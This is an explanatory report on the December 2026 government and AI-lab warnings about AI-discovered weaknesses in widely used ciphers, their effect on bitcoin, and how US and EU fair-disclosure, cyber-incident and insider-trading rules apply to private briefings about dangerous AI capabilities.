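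Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a third text, the two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). The companies supported the government's guidance and promised to help organisations follow it.

Prince's posts on X were the fourth message, and the only one to name kinds of cryptography that the public should assume were unsafe. Shostack (2026) writes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

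The NSA's guidance named algorithms in a list of things for operators to look for. Valsorda posted his interpretation within half an hour of Axios' first report, Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought that RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might serve as a stopgap, and that the new standards were fine.

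Others were less sure the list meant so much. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so a missing algorithm may simply be one the agency never adopted. He still found something slightly odd about which algorithms it had singled out.

### From 3 to 5 December

UK cybersecurity officials confirmed on 3 December that an undisclosed discovery existed and said it posed "no immediate threat", according to The Register, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The officials had therefore heard at least the outline by then, though nobody has said when or from whom.

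NIST sets the civilian encryption standards, so people looked to it for an explanation. At half past five that afternoon it posted *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*. NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems, and promised to re-examine how long the older ciphers, which it did not name, would remain adequate. Soghoian notes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer to the published lattice papers and that NIST did not link to the statement from its home page.

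NIST's silence is strange because CAISI, one of the two bodies that the labs had been telling about their progress, is part of NIST. CAISI's staff may have been unable to share what they knew with NIST's cryptographers, or NIST may have known and kept to an agreed line, but outsiders can't tell which.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a NIST-approved curve used across much of the internet, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They would call the curve broken if an attack could find a key in 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, which is about 270 million times faster. Even then, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years. These figures are only an illustration, and the real ones are secret. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much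 into the advisories, which he saw as a strategic priority and not an emergency.

On Saturday 5 December the two labs published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which OpenAI posted with the names reversed in the title. They confirmed that the government's warning had been about their findings, and said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and consulted closely with officials on "what to disclose and when". The labs aim to replace their own ciphers in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and critical systems will be finished sooner. Officials in the US and elsewhere had been aiming for 2031. The labs' timetable is probably the most informative part of the statement, because it costs them money.

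The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads its task force on advanced AI. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Caputo and colleagues describe the coordinated messages as an attempt to avoid repeating the week's "chaotic rollout".

Bitcoin holders learned things when everyone else did, so the table puts them with the public.

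| Date | US officials | Briefed companies | Independent cryptographers | Bitcoin holders and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer to November | NSA and CAISI hear from the labs; the NSA asks for a pause | The labs know their own findings; nobody has said when the other firms heard | Anthropic's July results, which they can check | The government wants faster change because of quantum computers |
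| 30 November | The private findings and the reported pause | As before | The lattice papers, which they can also check | Rumours, and a report that OpenAI has paused |
| 2 December | What the warnings leave out | Cloudflare knows "something" that it can't fully share | The NSA's list of algorithms, from which Valsorda infers a weakness in 256-bit curves | AI companies have found something, and officials describe it in two different tones |
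| 3 December | As before, though NIST's share is unclear | As before | Schneier's unnamed source points to P-256 | British officials confirm a discovery; NIST names no cipher |
| 5 December | As before | As before | Two labs made findings separately, unrelated to the lattice papers | No immediate threat, according to the labs; still no cipher named |

The third column of the table oversimplifies what the companies were told. Eight companies signed the statement of 2 December, and Sabin and Olson report private briefings, but only Prince has described one, so the other companies may have heard as much as Cloudflare did or much less. The fourth column leaves out any academic cryptographers who had private briefings.

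### What the warnings did to bitcoin

Bitcoin fell 14% on 3 December, from above $59,000 to about $51,000, and CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* linked the fall to the NSA's warning. The price was back above $54,000 by late that morning, but by Saturday it was about $43,300, more than a quarter below its level before the warning. The labs' statement lifted it to nearly $44,700, but The Rupture Brief reports that the gain had gone by mid-afternoon.

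A few days of prices aren't enough to separate the effect of the warnings from everything else that moves bitcoin, including forced sales once a fall begins. But it makes sense that the labs' reassurance did little for the price. Their statement said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new standards were sound. Bitcoin doesn't use those standards for its signatures, and the statement doesn't mention elliptic curves, which bitcoin uses instead.

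Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply over the same days. The people who knew most about the findings worked for companies and agencies, some of which knew roughly when the news would come out. Securities law determines whether any of them could lawfully have traded on it.

Naming the cipher might not have helped bitcoin holders on the day of the announcement. If the announcement had confirmed that bitcoin's curve was weaker, the price would presumably have fallen further. If it had said the curve was unaffected, many people would not have sold at a loss. It did neither, so holders had to guess, and the price fell as those who feared the worst sold.

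### Was it right to be vague?

The case for withholding the method is strong because replacing the ciphers will take years, and in the meantime any state rich enough to run a published method could use it. The labs say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Whether to name the affected ciphers is harder to decide. Attackers who know the name know where to look, and AI has made such hints more useful this year. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night with little more than a hint that a flaw existed. Officials could also argue that the name doesn't help defenders, because the remedy is the same whichever cipher is weak.

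That last point is only half true, because few organisations can adopt the new standards at once. A hospital might have a scanner that can't run ML-KEM until its maker updates it in 2028. In the meantime, the hospital might be able to switch from a 256-bit curve to P-384 or RSA. On Valsorda's reading, this would be worth doing. Prince's first advice, to assume the worst about RSA and all elliptic curves, suggests it would be pointless. The hospital can't know which of them is right, but somebody in Washington could easily tell it.

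The names also didn't stay very secret. Garrett doubts Valsorda's inference, and it may be wrong, but the vagueness seems to have been better at keeping the names from hospital administrators than from spies.

Soghoian objects that the secrecy left people to rely on rumour while the experts kept quiet. He fears that panic will cause a rush like the one to fix computers before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing that came before it. Hurried changes to encryption can take important systems offline. It is too early to know whether this will happen. Some alarm was surely useful, since the NSA had urged the same change for years with limited effect. But frightened organisations may start with whatever is easiest to change, while the NSA and NIST want them to start with their most critical systems.

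Officials also worried about panic, but vague reassurance is a poor way to prevent it. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Haste could explain why the messages clashed.

The labs' statement included two facts that would have helped a good deal on Wednesday. The weaknesses had nothing to do with Monday's lattice papers, and they left the post-quantum standards intact, which the labs said plainly only on Saturday. Neither fact would have been much use to an attacker. People who had read that week that AI was attacking post-quantum encryption had reason to wonder why the government wanted everyone to switch to it, and officials and companies left them wondering for three days with no obvious security benefit.

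The method should have stayed secret, and the basic facts should have come out at once. It is harder to say whether the cipher should have been named. Before the NSA published its guidance, there was a reasonable argument for withholding the name. Afterwards, the agency had given a strong hint to anyone able to interpret it, and confirming or correcting that hint would probably have helped defenders more than attackers.

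The labs are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is sensible, since keeping a method secret does less good if any customer can ask a model to rediscover it. But independent cryptographers use these models too, and unless the labs make exceptions for them, outsiders will find it harder to check what the labs and the government say about encryption.

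### What is still secret

As of early December, neither the labs nor the government had disclosed:

- which ciphers and key sizes the findings affect
- how much computing power an attack would need
- when each lab found its weaknesses, and when it told the government
- whether the two labs found the same weaknesses
- which companies, allied governments and academics have had briefings, and what they promised in return
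- how far the research pause extends, and what would end it

The fourth item affects how long the secret can last. If Anthropic and OpenAI independently reached the same result within a few months, a third lab anywhere could well do the same. If they found different weaknesses, there may be more to find. The labs have not explained why the dates are sensitive, though an exact date might help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to find such weaknesses.

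No one has set a date for telling the rest, either. Under the usual 90-day rule for software flaws, a researcher who reported something in October would be free to publish in January. A short deadline makes little sense when the repair takes years, but without any deadline the labs and officials can put off the decision indefinitely. The first real clue may come from NIST, which has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ciphers. If it drops 256-bit curves well before RSA, most people will conclude that the undisclosed findings concern those curves.

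## What fair-disclosure rules require

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, less than two weeks before the NSA issued its warning about encryption on 2 December. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the sum raised at $81.3 billion, the most in any first sale of shares. In the United States, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") bars a listed company from giving important news about itself to favoured investors before everyone else. The rule covers very few private briefings about dangerous capabilities, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, deliberately kept it narrow.

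### Why the SEC adopted it

In the late 1990s, companies often warned securities analysts and large investors about disappointing earnings before they told the public. Those who heard early could sell before the price fell, at the expense of whoever bought from them. *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced the SEC's fair-disclosure rule, compared the practice with insider trading because in both cases people profit from their access rather than from skill or hard work. Insider trading law didn't clearly forbid the practice, partly because courts asked whether the person who passed on the news had gained something personally.

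The SEC also worried that managers were using early access to news to win favour with analysts. It cited reports that some companies shut critical analysts out of calls, which gave the others a reason to write favourably. Companies no longer had a practical reason to tell only some investors, because webcasts now let them reach every investor at once.

The proposal drew nearly 6,000 comment letters. Most came from individual investors who wanted the rule, some of whom were surprised that the law did not already forbid the practice. Many companies and lawyers objected that executives can't always judge on the spot which facts are important and would stop talking to outsiders altogether.

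The SEC's draft rule covered news given to anybody outside the company. Commenters said this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers, business partners and government regulators, so the SEC limited the rule to recipients who were likely to trade on the news or advise others to. AI labs now brief mostly the same groups that the SEC left out in 2000.

### The rule, step by step

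Regulation FD applies to an "issuer", which here means a company that has registered a class of its securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It does not apply to foreign governments or to most foreign companies. The issuer is responsible for disclosures by its senior officials and by other staff who regularly talk to investors or market professionals. If a manager tells a junior employee to pass something on, the manager is responsible. An employee who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company is not speaking for it.

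The news must be material, nonpublic and about the issuer or its securities. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event may not happen, courts weigh both its probability and the size of its effect (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, 2025). A 10% chance that the government will withdraw a lab's main product could easily be material, while a 10% chance that it will delay a minor one probably isn't. The SEC refused to write a list of facts that always count, but it named some that companies should check carefully, including "new products or discoveries".

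The Code of Federal Regulations' *General rule regarding selective disclosure* lists four kinds of recipient:

- brokers, dealers and people associated with them
- investment advisers, large institutional investment managers and people associated with them
- investment companies, hedge funds and their affiliates
- holders of the issuer's securities, if it is reasonably foreseeable that they will trade on the information

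A company may still tell these recipients first if they owe it a duty of trust or confidence, as its lawyers, bankers and accountants do, or if they expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The rule also exempts most communications connected with a registered sale of shares. It originally exempted disclosures to credit-rating agencies too, but Congress ended that exemption in 2010.

If no exemption applies, the deadline for telling the public depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic, the disclosure is intentional and the company must tell the public at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, the company must tell the public "promptly", which means as soon as reasonably practicable. It must do so within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure and realising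 that it matters, or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. For example, if an executive accidentally reveals such information at dinner on a Friday and a senior official realises that night, the company has until the market opens on Monday at the latest.

A company can tell the public through a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for reporting important events between regular reports, or through any other method reasonably designed to reach investors broadly. In 2013, after Netflix's chief executive announced a viewing record on a personal Facebook page, the SEC said social media could qualify if the company had told investors which accounts to follow. Matthew Prince's 2 December posts about encryption would meet that standard only if Cloudflare had told investors to look for news on his account.

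### Which labs it covers

Fair-disclosure rules cover Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its pricing announcement that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on 18 November, and a company must register its shares to list them on Nasdaq. The exemption for foreign companies doesn't apply because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation.

The date matters because Anthropic's private talks with the NSA began in the summer, when it was not yet a public company and Regulation FD did not apply to it. The law on share sales did apply to its offering, and it requires a prospectus to include the material facts. It's arguable whether the encryption findings were material to investors in Anthropic. The weaknesses were in other people's systems as well as its own, and the reported pause affected one line of research.

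The exemption for share offerings was still available on 2 December. Dealers must normally deliver a prospectus for 25 days after a new listing, and the offering is treated as lasting at least that long for this purpose. But the exemption covers only communications made in connection with the offering, so an executive who told a fund about a cipher for some other reason could not rely on it.

The rule does not cover OpenAI. The company filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but a confidential draft does not make a company an issuer under the rule. In September Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, and Garfinkle (2026) gave the new date as 2027 in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Microsoft, Meta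 and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, went public in June.

The two labs that found the encryption weaknesses are under different rules. If OpenAI briefed a hedge fund that owned some of its shares, Regulation FD would not apply, but Anthropic in the same position would have to get a promise of confidentiality or tell the public. The general ban on securities fraud applies to both.

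### Telling the NSA

A listed lab can tell the NSA about a dangerous capability without telling its shareholders. The SEC's fair-disclosure rule covers disclosures to recipients such as brokers, investment advisers and funds, and the SEC wrote in 2000 that the rule should not interfere with communications to government agencies. If an official personally owned shares in the lab, the rule would cover telling that official only if the lab could reasonably foresee that the official would trade.

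Regulation FD doesn't require the lab to publish anything afterwards either. If the NSA asks the lab to stop a research project, the request may be material news about the lab, but the rule applies only when the lab passes that news to an investor. The lab can comply by telling no investors.

### Telling a customer who promises confidentiality

Regulation FD doesn't apply when a lab briefs an ordinary customer, such as a software supplier that owns no shares in the lab. A confidentiality agreement may still be wise for other reasons.

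The confidentiality agreement does matter when the recipient is a bank. JPMorganChase, a Glasswing partner, owns a large securities dealer. US law treats a company that controls a dealer as associated with it, so the rule, read literally, covers the whole group, including the engineers who use Mythos to look for flaws. A promise of confidentiality is enough to comply, and SEC staff have said that the recipient needn't also promise not to trade, since someone who broke confidence by trading could face insider trading charges.

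Since May, though, Anthropic has let Glasswing partners publish their findings, and a partner that is allowed to publish something hasn't agreed to keep it confidential. This rarely matters for a bug in the partner's own software, because investors would learn little about Anthropic from it. But if Anthropic told the same partner that its next model had failed a safety test, it would need a separate promise from the partner to keep that confidential.

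### Telling a customer who owns shares

Several of Anthropic's most important customers are also among its largest shareholders. After the listing, Amazon is projected to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.8% if it converted them all (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale, which Anthropic (2026) says closed on 20 November. Counting Amazon, at least five of the eleven partners that Anthropic named when it launched Glasswing now own part of it.

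These shareholders mostly hold non-voting stock, which generally becomes ordinary voting stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The lack of votes makes no difference here, since Regulation FD refers to any holder of the issuer's securities. The test is whether the lab can foresee that the holder will trade on the news.

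If Anthropic warns Amazon's security engineers about a flaw in Amazon's cloud software, it has no reason to expect them to buy or sell Anthropic shares because of it. But if Amazon's finance team were deciding whether to sell part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive told them that a flagship model was about to be withdrawn, the risk of them trading on the news would be obvious. In practice, Anthropic can avoid judging each case by requiring confidentiality, as large commercial contracts normally do.

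The agreement still lets Amazon know more than a small shareholder, provided that Amazon keeps the information confidential and obeys the law on trading. Amazon would know more even if Anthropic never briefed it. EconoTimes reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, which collect payment from the customers. The providers can see much of the company's sales as they happen, and Regulation FD doesn't cover what a shareholder learns for itself. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

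### Telling an investment fund

The SEC wrote its fair-disclosure rule with recipients such as funds in mind. If Anthropic had already been listed on 12 June, and an investor-relations officer had told a fund manager at 2 p.m. about the government's reported 1 p.m. call on Fable 5, the fund would have had two hours to sell before the market closed. The company would have had to publish the news when the officer told the manager, unless the fund had first agreed to keep it secret.

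Hints can break the rule too. The SEC said that a company can't make material information immaterial by splitting it into smaller pieces. But a company can give an analyst an immaterial fact, even if the analyst combines it with others and reaches a valuable conclusion. A lab that told a fund in November that it was replacing its own ciphers years ahead of schedule would have been close to the line between the two. Most people would have taken this for routine maintenance, but a specialist might have guessed the reason.

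Repeating an old public statement can also be news. SEC staff advise companies that privately confirm their own forecasts to consider whether doing so gives the listener new information, for instance because time has passed since the original forecast. A fund manager might ask Anthropic next spring whether it still sees no immediate threat from the encryption weaknesses. A yes may be very valuable to the manager if nobody outside the company has heard anything for months.

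### Enforcement

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. Shareholders can't sue for a breach of the rule alone, and the SEC promised not to punish honest mistakes about whether something was material. The SEC has brought few cases in 26 years, most of them about earnings.

Some of the other cases are closer to what a lab might do. In 2002, in one of the first cases, the SEC charged the security company Secure Computing because its chief executive had told fund managers about an important contract before the company announced it. In 2013, an investor-relations executive at the solar company First Solar paid $50,000 to settle charges over private calls in 2011. He had indicated to analysts and investors that the company would not receive an expected loan guarantee from the US Department of Energy. The SEC did not charge First Solar, which had cooperated and published the news the next morning.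 A lab would be in a similar position if it knew the government was about to block its model.

In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's fair-disclosure case against the software company Siebel Systems, whose finance chief had sounded more optimistic in private meetings than the company had in public. The judge thought the SEC had scrutinized his words far too closely, and that this could discourage companies from speaking.

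AT&T paid the largest penalty so far, $6.25 million in 2022, and three of its executives paid $25,000 each. The SEC alleged that in 2016 the executives had phoned analysts at about 20 firms, one by one, to get them to lower their revenue forecasts. AT&T's revenue in 2022 was about $120 billion, so the fine can't have hurt much. A public accusation of favouritism probably deters companies more, particularly one that has just sold its shares on a reputation for responsibility.

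### What happened when companies had to stop

Researchers have tested the objections raised in 2000, mostly by comparing markets before and after the rule took effect. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang, 2003) compared the rule's first three quarters with earlier ones. Companies published substantially more forward-looking information about their earnings, which is fairly strong evidence against the prediction that they would simply go silent. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to where they ended up afterwards. Analysts' forecasts did not become reliably better or worse.

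Small companies did worse than the average suggests. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira found in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2007) that small firms lost about 17% of the analysts who followed them, on average, while large firms gained about 7%. Small firms also had to offer investors a higher return to raise money, especially if they had complicated businesses or had lost analysts. Analysts probably dropped small firms because private access had been part of what made them worth following.

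Brian Bushee, Dawn Matsumoto and Gregory Miller made a neater comparison in 2004. They compared companies that had kept their conference calls closed before the rule with companies that had already opened theirs to everyone, for which the rule changed little. The closed-call companies became slightly more likely to stop holding calls.

A 2005 study by Philippe Jorion, Zhu Liu and Charles Shi examined credit-rating agencies, which were then exempt from the fair-disclosure rule and could still hear company secrets. Share prices reacted much more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect. The agencies' opinions seem to have become more valuable once analysts could no longer hear the same information. An AI lab's briefed partners are in a similar position today, except that rating agencies had to publish their conclusions to keep the exemption.

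None of these studies is an experiment. The technology bubble was collapsing when the rule began, and in early 2001 US exchanges switched from pricing shares in fractions to pricing them in cents, which changed trading costs. Another study, by Warren Bailey and colleagues, found that the rule had no significant effect on price volatility after accounting for that switch. The comparison between companies with open and closed calls handles these problems best, because the collapse and the pricing change affected both groups.

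These results suggest that a rule requiring labs to publish whatever they tell any outsider would not stop them from talking to outsiders entirely, though it might hurt the smallest organisations most. A lab would still find ways to work with Microsoft, but it might stop briefing a regional hospital if every such conversation required an announcement.

### Investors the rule leaves out

Regulation FD covers only information about the issuer, even if that information also affects other companies. That limit would have made little difference to shareholders in CrowdStrike and the other security companies whose shares fell on the news of Mythos. If Anthropic had been listed and had told a fund about Mythos early, it would probably have had to tell everyone, including those shareholders, because a major new product is important to Anthropic's own investors.

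Regulation FD might not cover a leak about an encryption weakness. Suppose a publicly traded AI lab finds that the elliptic curve securing bitcoin is much weaker than people think, and one of its executives tells a hedge fund. The lab sells no encryption and owns no bitcoin, so its lawyers could argue that the finding is not material to its own shares. If they are right, the executive has not broken Regulation FD and the lab does not have to tell the public, even though the fund now knows enough to bet heavily against bitcoin. A regulator could answer that finding such a weakness is an important "discovery" because it shows how good the lab's models are. The fund might also break the law by trading, but that depends on the rules against insider trading and market manipulation, which have different tests.

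Bitcoin holders have a further problem, because no company issues bitcoin. The EU's rules on crypto-assets require issuers, and those who offer an asset or seek to have it traded, to publish inside information that directly concerns them. The duty would not cover a lab that had discovered a weak curve, because the lab would be none of these.

The SEC's reasons for Regulation FD also apply to people who hold other assets. If it's unfair for a few people to profit from access to a company's executives by trading its shares, it's hard to see why it would be fair for them to do so by trading bitcoin. But Regulation FD corrects a leak by making the company publish the information. That works for an earnings figure, which threatens nobody's security, but publishing an attack on a cipher could hurt almost everyone. For dangerous capabilities, banning disclosure to likely traders who haven't promised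 confidentiality makes more sense than requiring disclosure to the public.

### Rules that allow a delay

Other disclosure rules allow some secrecy. In 2023 the SEC added an item to Form 8-K that requires a listed company to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the incident and its effects, but can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The item covers unauthorised events on the company's own systems. If spies stole the encryption findings from Anthropic's servers and the theft was material, Anthropic would have to report it. The item doesn't require Anthropic to report that it found the weaknesses.

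A company can postpone the report only if the US Attorney General determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, with up to another 30 if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days, but only for a national security risk. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC.

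AT&T used the procedure in 2024, after learning in April that hackers had copied records of calls and texts from nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 12 weeks after it found out. Its customers might well have preferred to know sooner, but they could later see who had authorised the delays and when. No such procedure covered the encryption findings. Under the one AT&T used, a delay that began at the end of October would run out around the end of February, unless the SEC agreed to extend it.

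The Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law on securities markets, has a national security exemption from its rules requiring listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Congress added the exemption in 1977. It is sometimes mistaken for a general licence to keep secrets from investors, but it covers only those rules. It applies to a company cooperating with a federal agency on national security if the agency's head gives the company a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary. In 2006 President George W. Bush assigned the president's role in this to the Director of National Intelligence, the office Jay Clayton now holds.

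A lab could perhaps use a directive to keep a secret government contract out of its accounting records, but not to excuse a private briefing to a fund, because the exemption doesn't cover Regulation FD. A separate SEC rule keeps classified information out of company filings. If officials had classified the encryption findings, a listed lab could not have published them on a Form 8-K or told a fund about them.

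Under Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company whose securities trade on an EU market must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, even if it has told nobody. It may delay on its own responsibility if publication is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the information does not contradict its last public statement on the subject. In June 2026, the last condition replaced a broader requirement that the delay not be likely to mislead the public. Once the company publishes, it must tell its national regulator about the delay and be able to explain it.

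Under Article 17, a company has to publish its secret if it starts to leak, and a sufficiently accurate rumour counts as a leak. A listed European lab with a secret about itself could therefore have had to publish it during a week like the first week of December. A bank can also delay publishing to protect the stability of the financial system, if its regulator agrees. There is no general exception for national security. Article 17 doesn't currently bind Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq, and it wouldn't have helped bitcoin holders, since it too covers only news about the company itself.

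| Rule | What a company may hold back | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation FD | Anything, until it tells a covered recipient who has not promised confidentiality | The company | Then it must publish simultaneously, or promptly after an accident |
| Form 8-K, cyber incidents | A material attack on its own systems | The Attorney General | 120 days in all, unless the SEC grants more |
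| Exchange Act, national security exemption | Matters that its books and accounting controls would normally record | The head of a federal agency, under presidential authority | One year, renewable |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 17 | Inside information about itself | The company, which must tell its regulator afterwards | Until a condition fails or the secret leaks |

The cyber item is the best model here for a secret that concerns public safety, because someone outside the company, the Attorney General, has to approve the delay, which ends on a known date. Its weakness is that the Attorney General belongs to the same government that may want to keep the secret for its own use.

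### Telling investors about AI risks

Strauss and colleagues, who work on the AI Disclosures Project at the US-based Social Science Research Council, proposed in October 2025 that listed companies tell investors much more about AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private at the time.

Researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up. They used a small language model to sort the filings whose text they could extract, and it rated 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Companies often filed under a voluntary catch-all heading, which the researchers take as a sign that companies don't know where AI news belongs. The sorting is crude, and companies will always report good news on a form for announcing business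 events. But the results support the researchers' point that investors hear about AI deals far more often than about AI failures.

They propose that the SEC should:

- publish guidance on which AI events and risks are material
- add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cyberattacks
- require a section in each annual report on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which outside suppliers it depends on
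- keep prosecuting companies that mislead investors about AI

To be reportable, an incident would have to have a meaningful effect on the business. Examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product needs. The Fable shutdown would have been reportable for some of Anthropic's customers. A listed company that decided on Friday 12 June that losing Fable was material would have had to report it by Thursday 18 June, nearly two weeks before the model came back.

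The proposal would do much less about dangerous capabilities, because Strauss and colleagues deliberately ignore what a model can do until it affects operations, customers or results. They argue that investors, courts and legislators already understand materiality, and that technical thresholds are arbitrary. That is reasonable for investors. But under this test, a lab that found a way to weaken a cipher would have nothing to report until the finding cost it money, even though people using other companies' software would be at risk. Their plan also copies the cyber item's four-day deadline without discussing the delay that item allows for national security. An AI incident such as a failed safeguard may need some of the same protection while the company repairs it.

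Strauss and colleagues' last proposal would require more private companies to register with the SEC. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to register, which is partly why Google and Facebook went public. Congress raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. The proposal would count the people behind these vehicles, exempt fewer employees, and make a company register once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. Anthropic has since come under the public-company rules by listing. Under the proposal, OpenAI, which has raised many times that amount, would have to register without waiting for a listing in 2027.

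## When trading on a private briefing is illegal

Regulation FD limits what a listed company may tell investors, while insider-trading law limits how people may use what they hear. In the United States, those limits depend mostly on how a person learned the information, so two people can make the same trade because of the same secret and only one may have broken the law.

Congress has never defined insider trading. Courts derived the ban from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbid deception in connection with buying or selling securities. A prosecutor therefore has to show that the trader deceived somebody, and the leading cases are mostly about who was deceived.

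### Who owes a duty to whom

Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that produced takeover documents. The clients disguised the company names, but he worked out several of them from other details, bought shares in the targets, and made a little over $30,000 when the bids became public. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship with the shareholders who sold to him, and so had no duty to tell them what he knew. The Court refused to create a general duty not to trade whenever one person knows more than another.

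A company's own executives do owe its shareholders a duty, but a person who trades on an insider's tip is liable only if the insider broke a duty by giving it and the recipient knew or should have known this. The insider breaks the duty only if he gains something personally from the tip. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance group, had told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was a huge fraud. Dirks investigated and told his clients, who sold more than $16 million of its securities before the public found out. The Court cleared Dirks because the officer had wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing.

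The gain doesn't have to be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), an investment banker gave secrets to his brother, who passed them to Bassam Salman, the banker's brother-in-law. The Court unanimously held that giving information to a relative who will trade on it is enough, because it's much like making the trade oneself and giving the relative the profit. Under these cases, a lab researcher who tells a cousin about a broken cipher so that the cousin can sell has given an illegal tip, but one who tells a reporter in order to warn the public probably has not, even if a fund manager hears of it and trades.

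### Taking information from its source

James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, because his firm worked for the bidder. But in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) the Supreme Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself. Lawyers call this misappropriation, and the same rule would apply to most people who traded on an AI briefing, since few of them work for the company whose shares would move.

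Under this theory, the offence is deceiving the source, so a trader who tells the source about the trade beforehand does not commit it, though the trader may be breaking some other duty. The Court accepted this odd result.

The trader must also owe the source a duty. Under an SEC rule, a promise of confidentiality creates one. The SEC sued the investor Mark Cuban for selling shares after a chief executive told him about a coming share sale. A trial judge ruled in 2009 that agreeing to keep information confidential is different from agreeing not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. An embargo that only forbids talking about a dangerous capability therefore leaves traders with a possible defence.

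*SEC v. Panuwat* extended misappropriation to trading in a company other than the one the secret was about. Matthew Panuwat worked for Medivation, a cancer-drug company. In 2016, minutes after learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he bought options on Incyte, a similar company, whose shares rose about 8% when the deal became public. In 2024 a jury found him liable, and the judge fined him about $321,000, three times his profit. The evidence included Medivation's trading policy, which covered the securities of other listed companies, such as its competitors and partners. Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A jury verdict in one trial court doesn't bind other judges, so the theory is less settled than O'Hagan's.

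An Anthropic employee who knew that the NSA was about to announce weaknesses in common ciphers could have bought shares in Cloudflare, which sells replacements for them. Whether that would be illegal might depend on how broadly Anthropic had worded its trading policy.

### What changes when the asset is bitcoin

Rule 10b-5 doesn't cover bitcoin because bitcoin isn't a security, but the rule does cover shares in a fund that holds bitcoin. Since 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has treated bitcoin as a commodity, like wheat or oil, under the Commodity Exchange Act.

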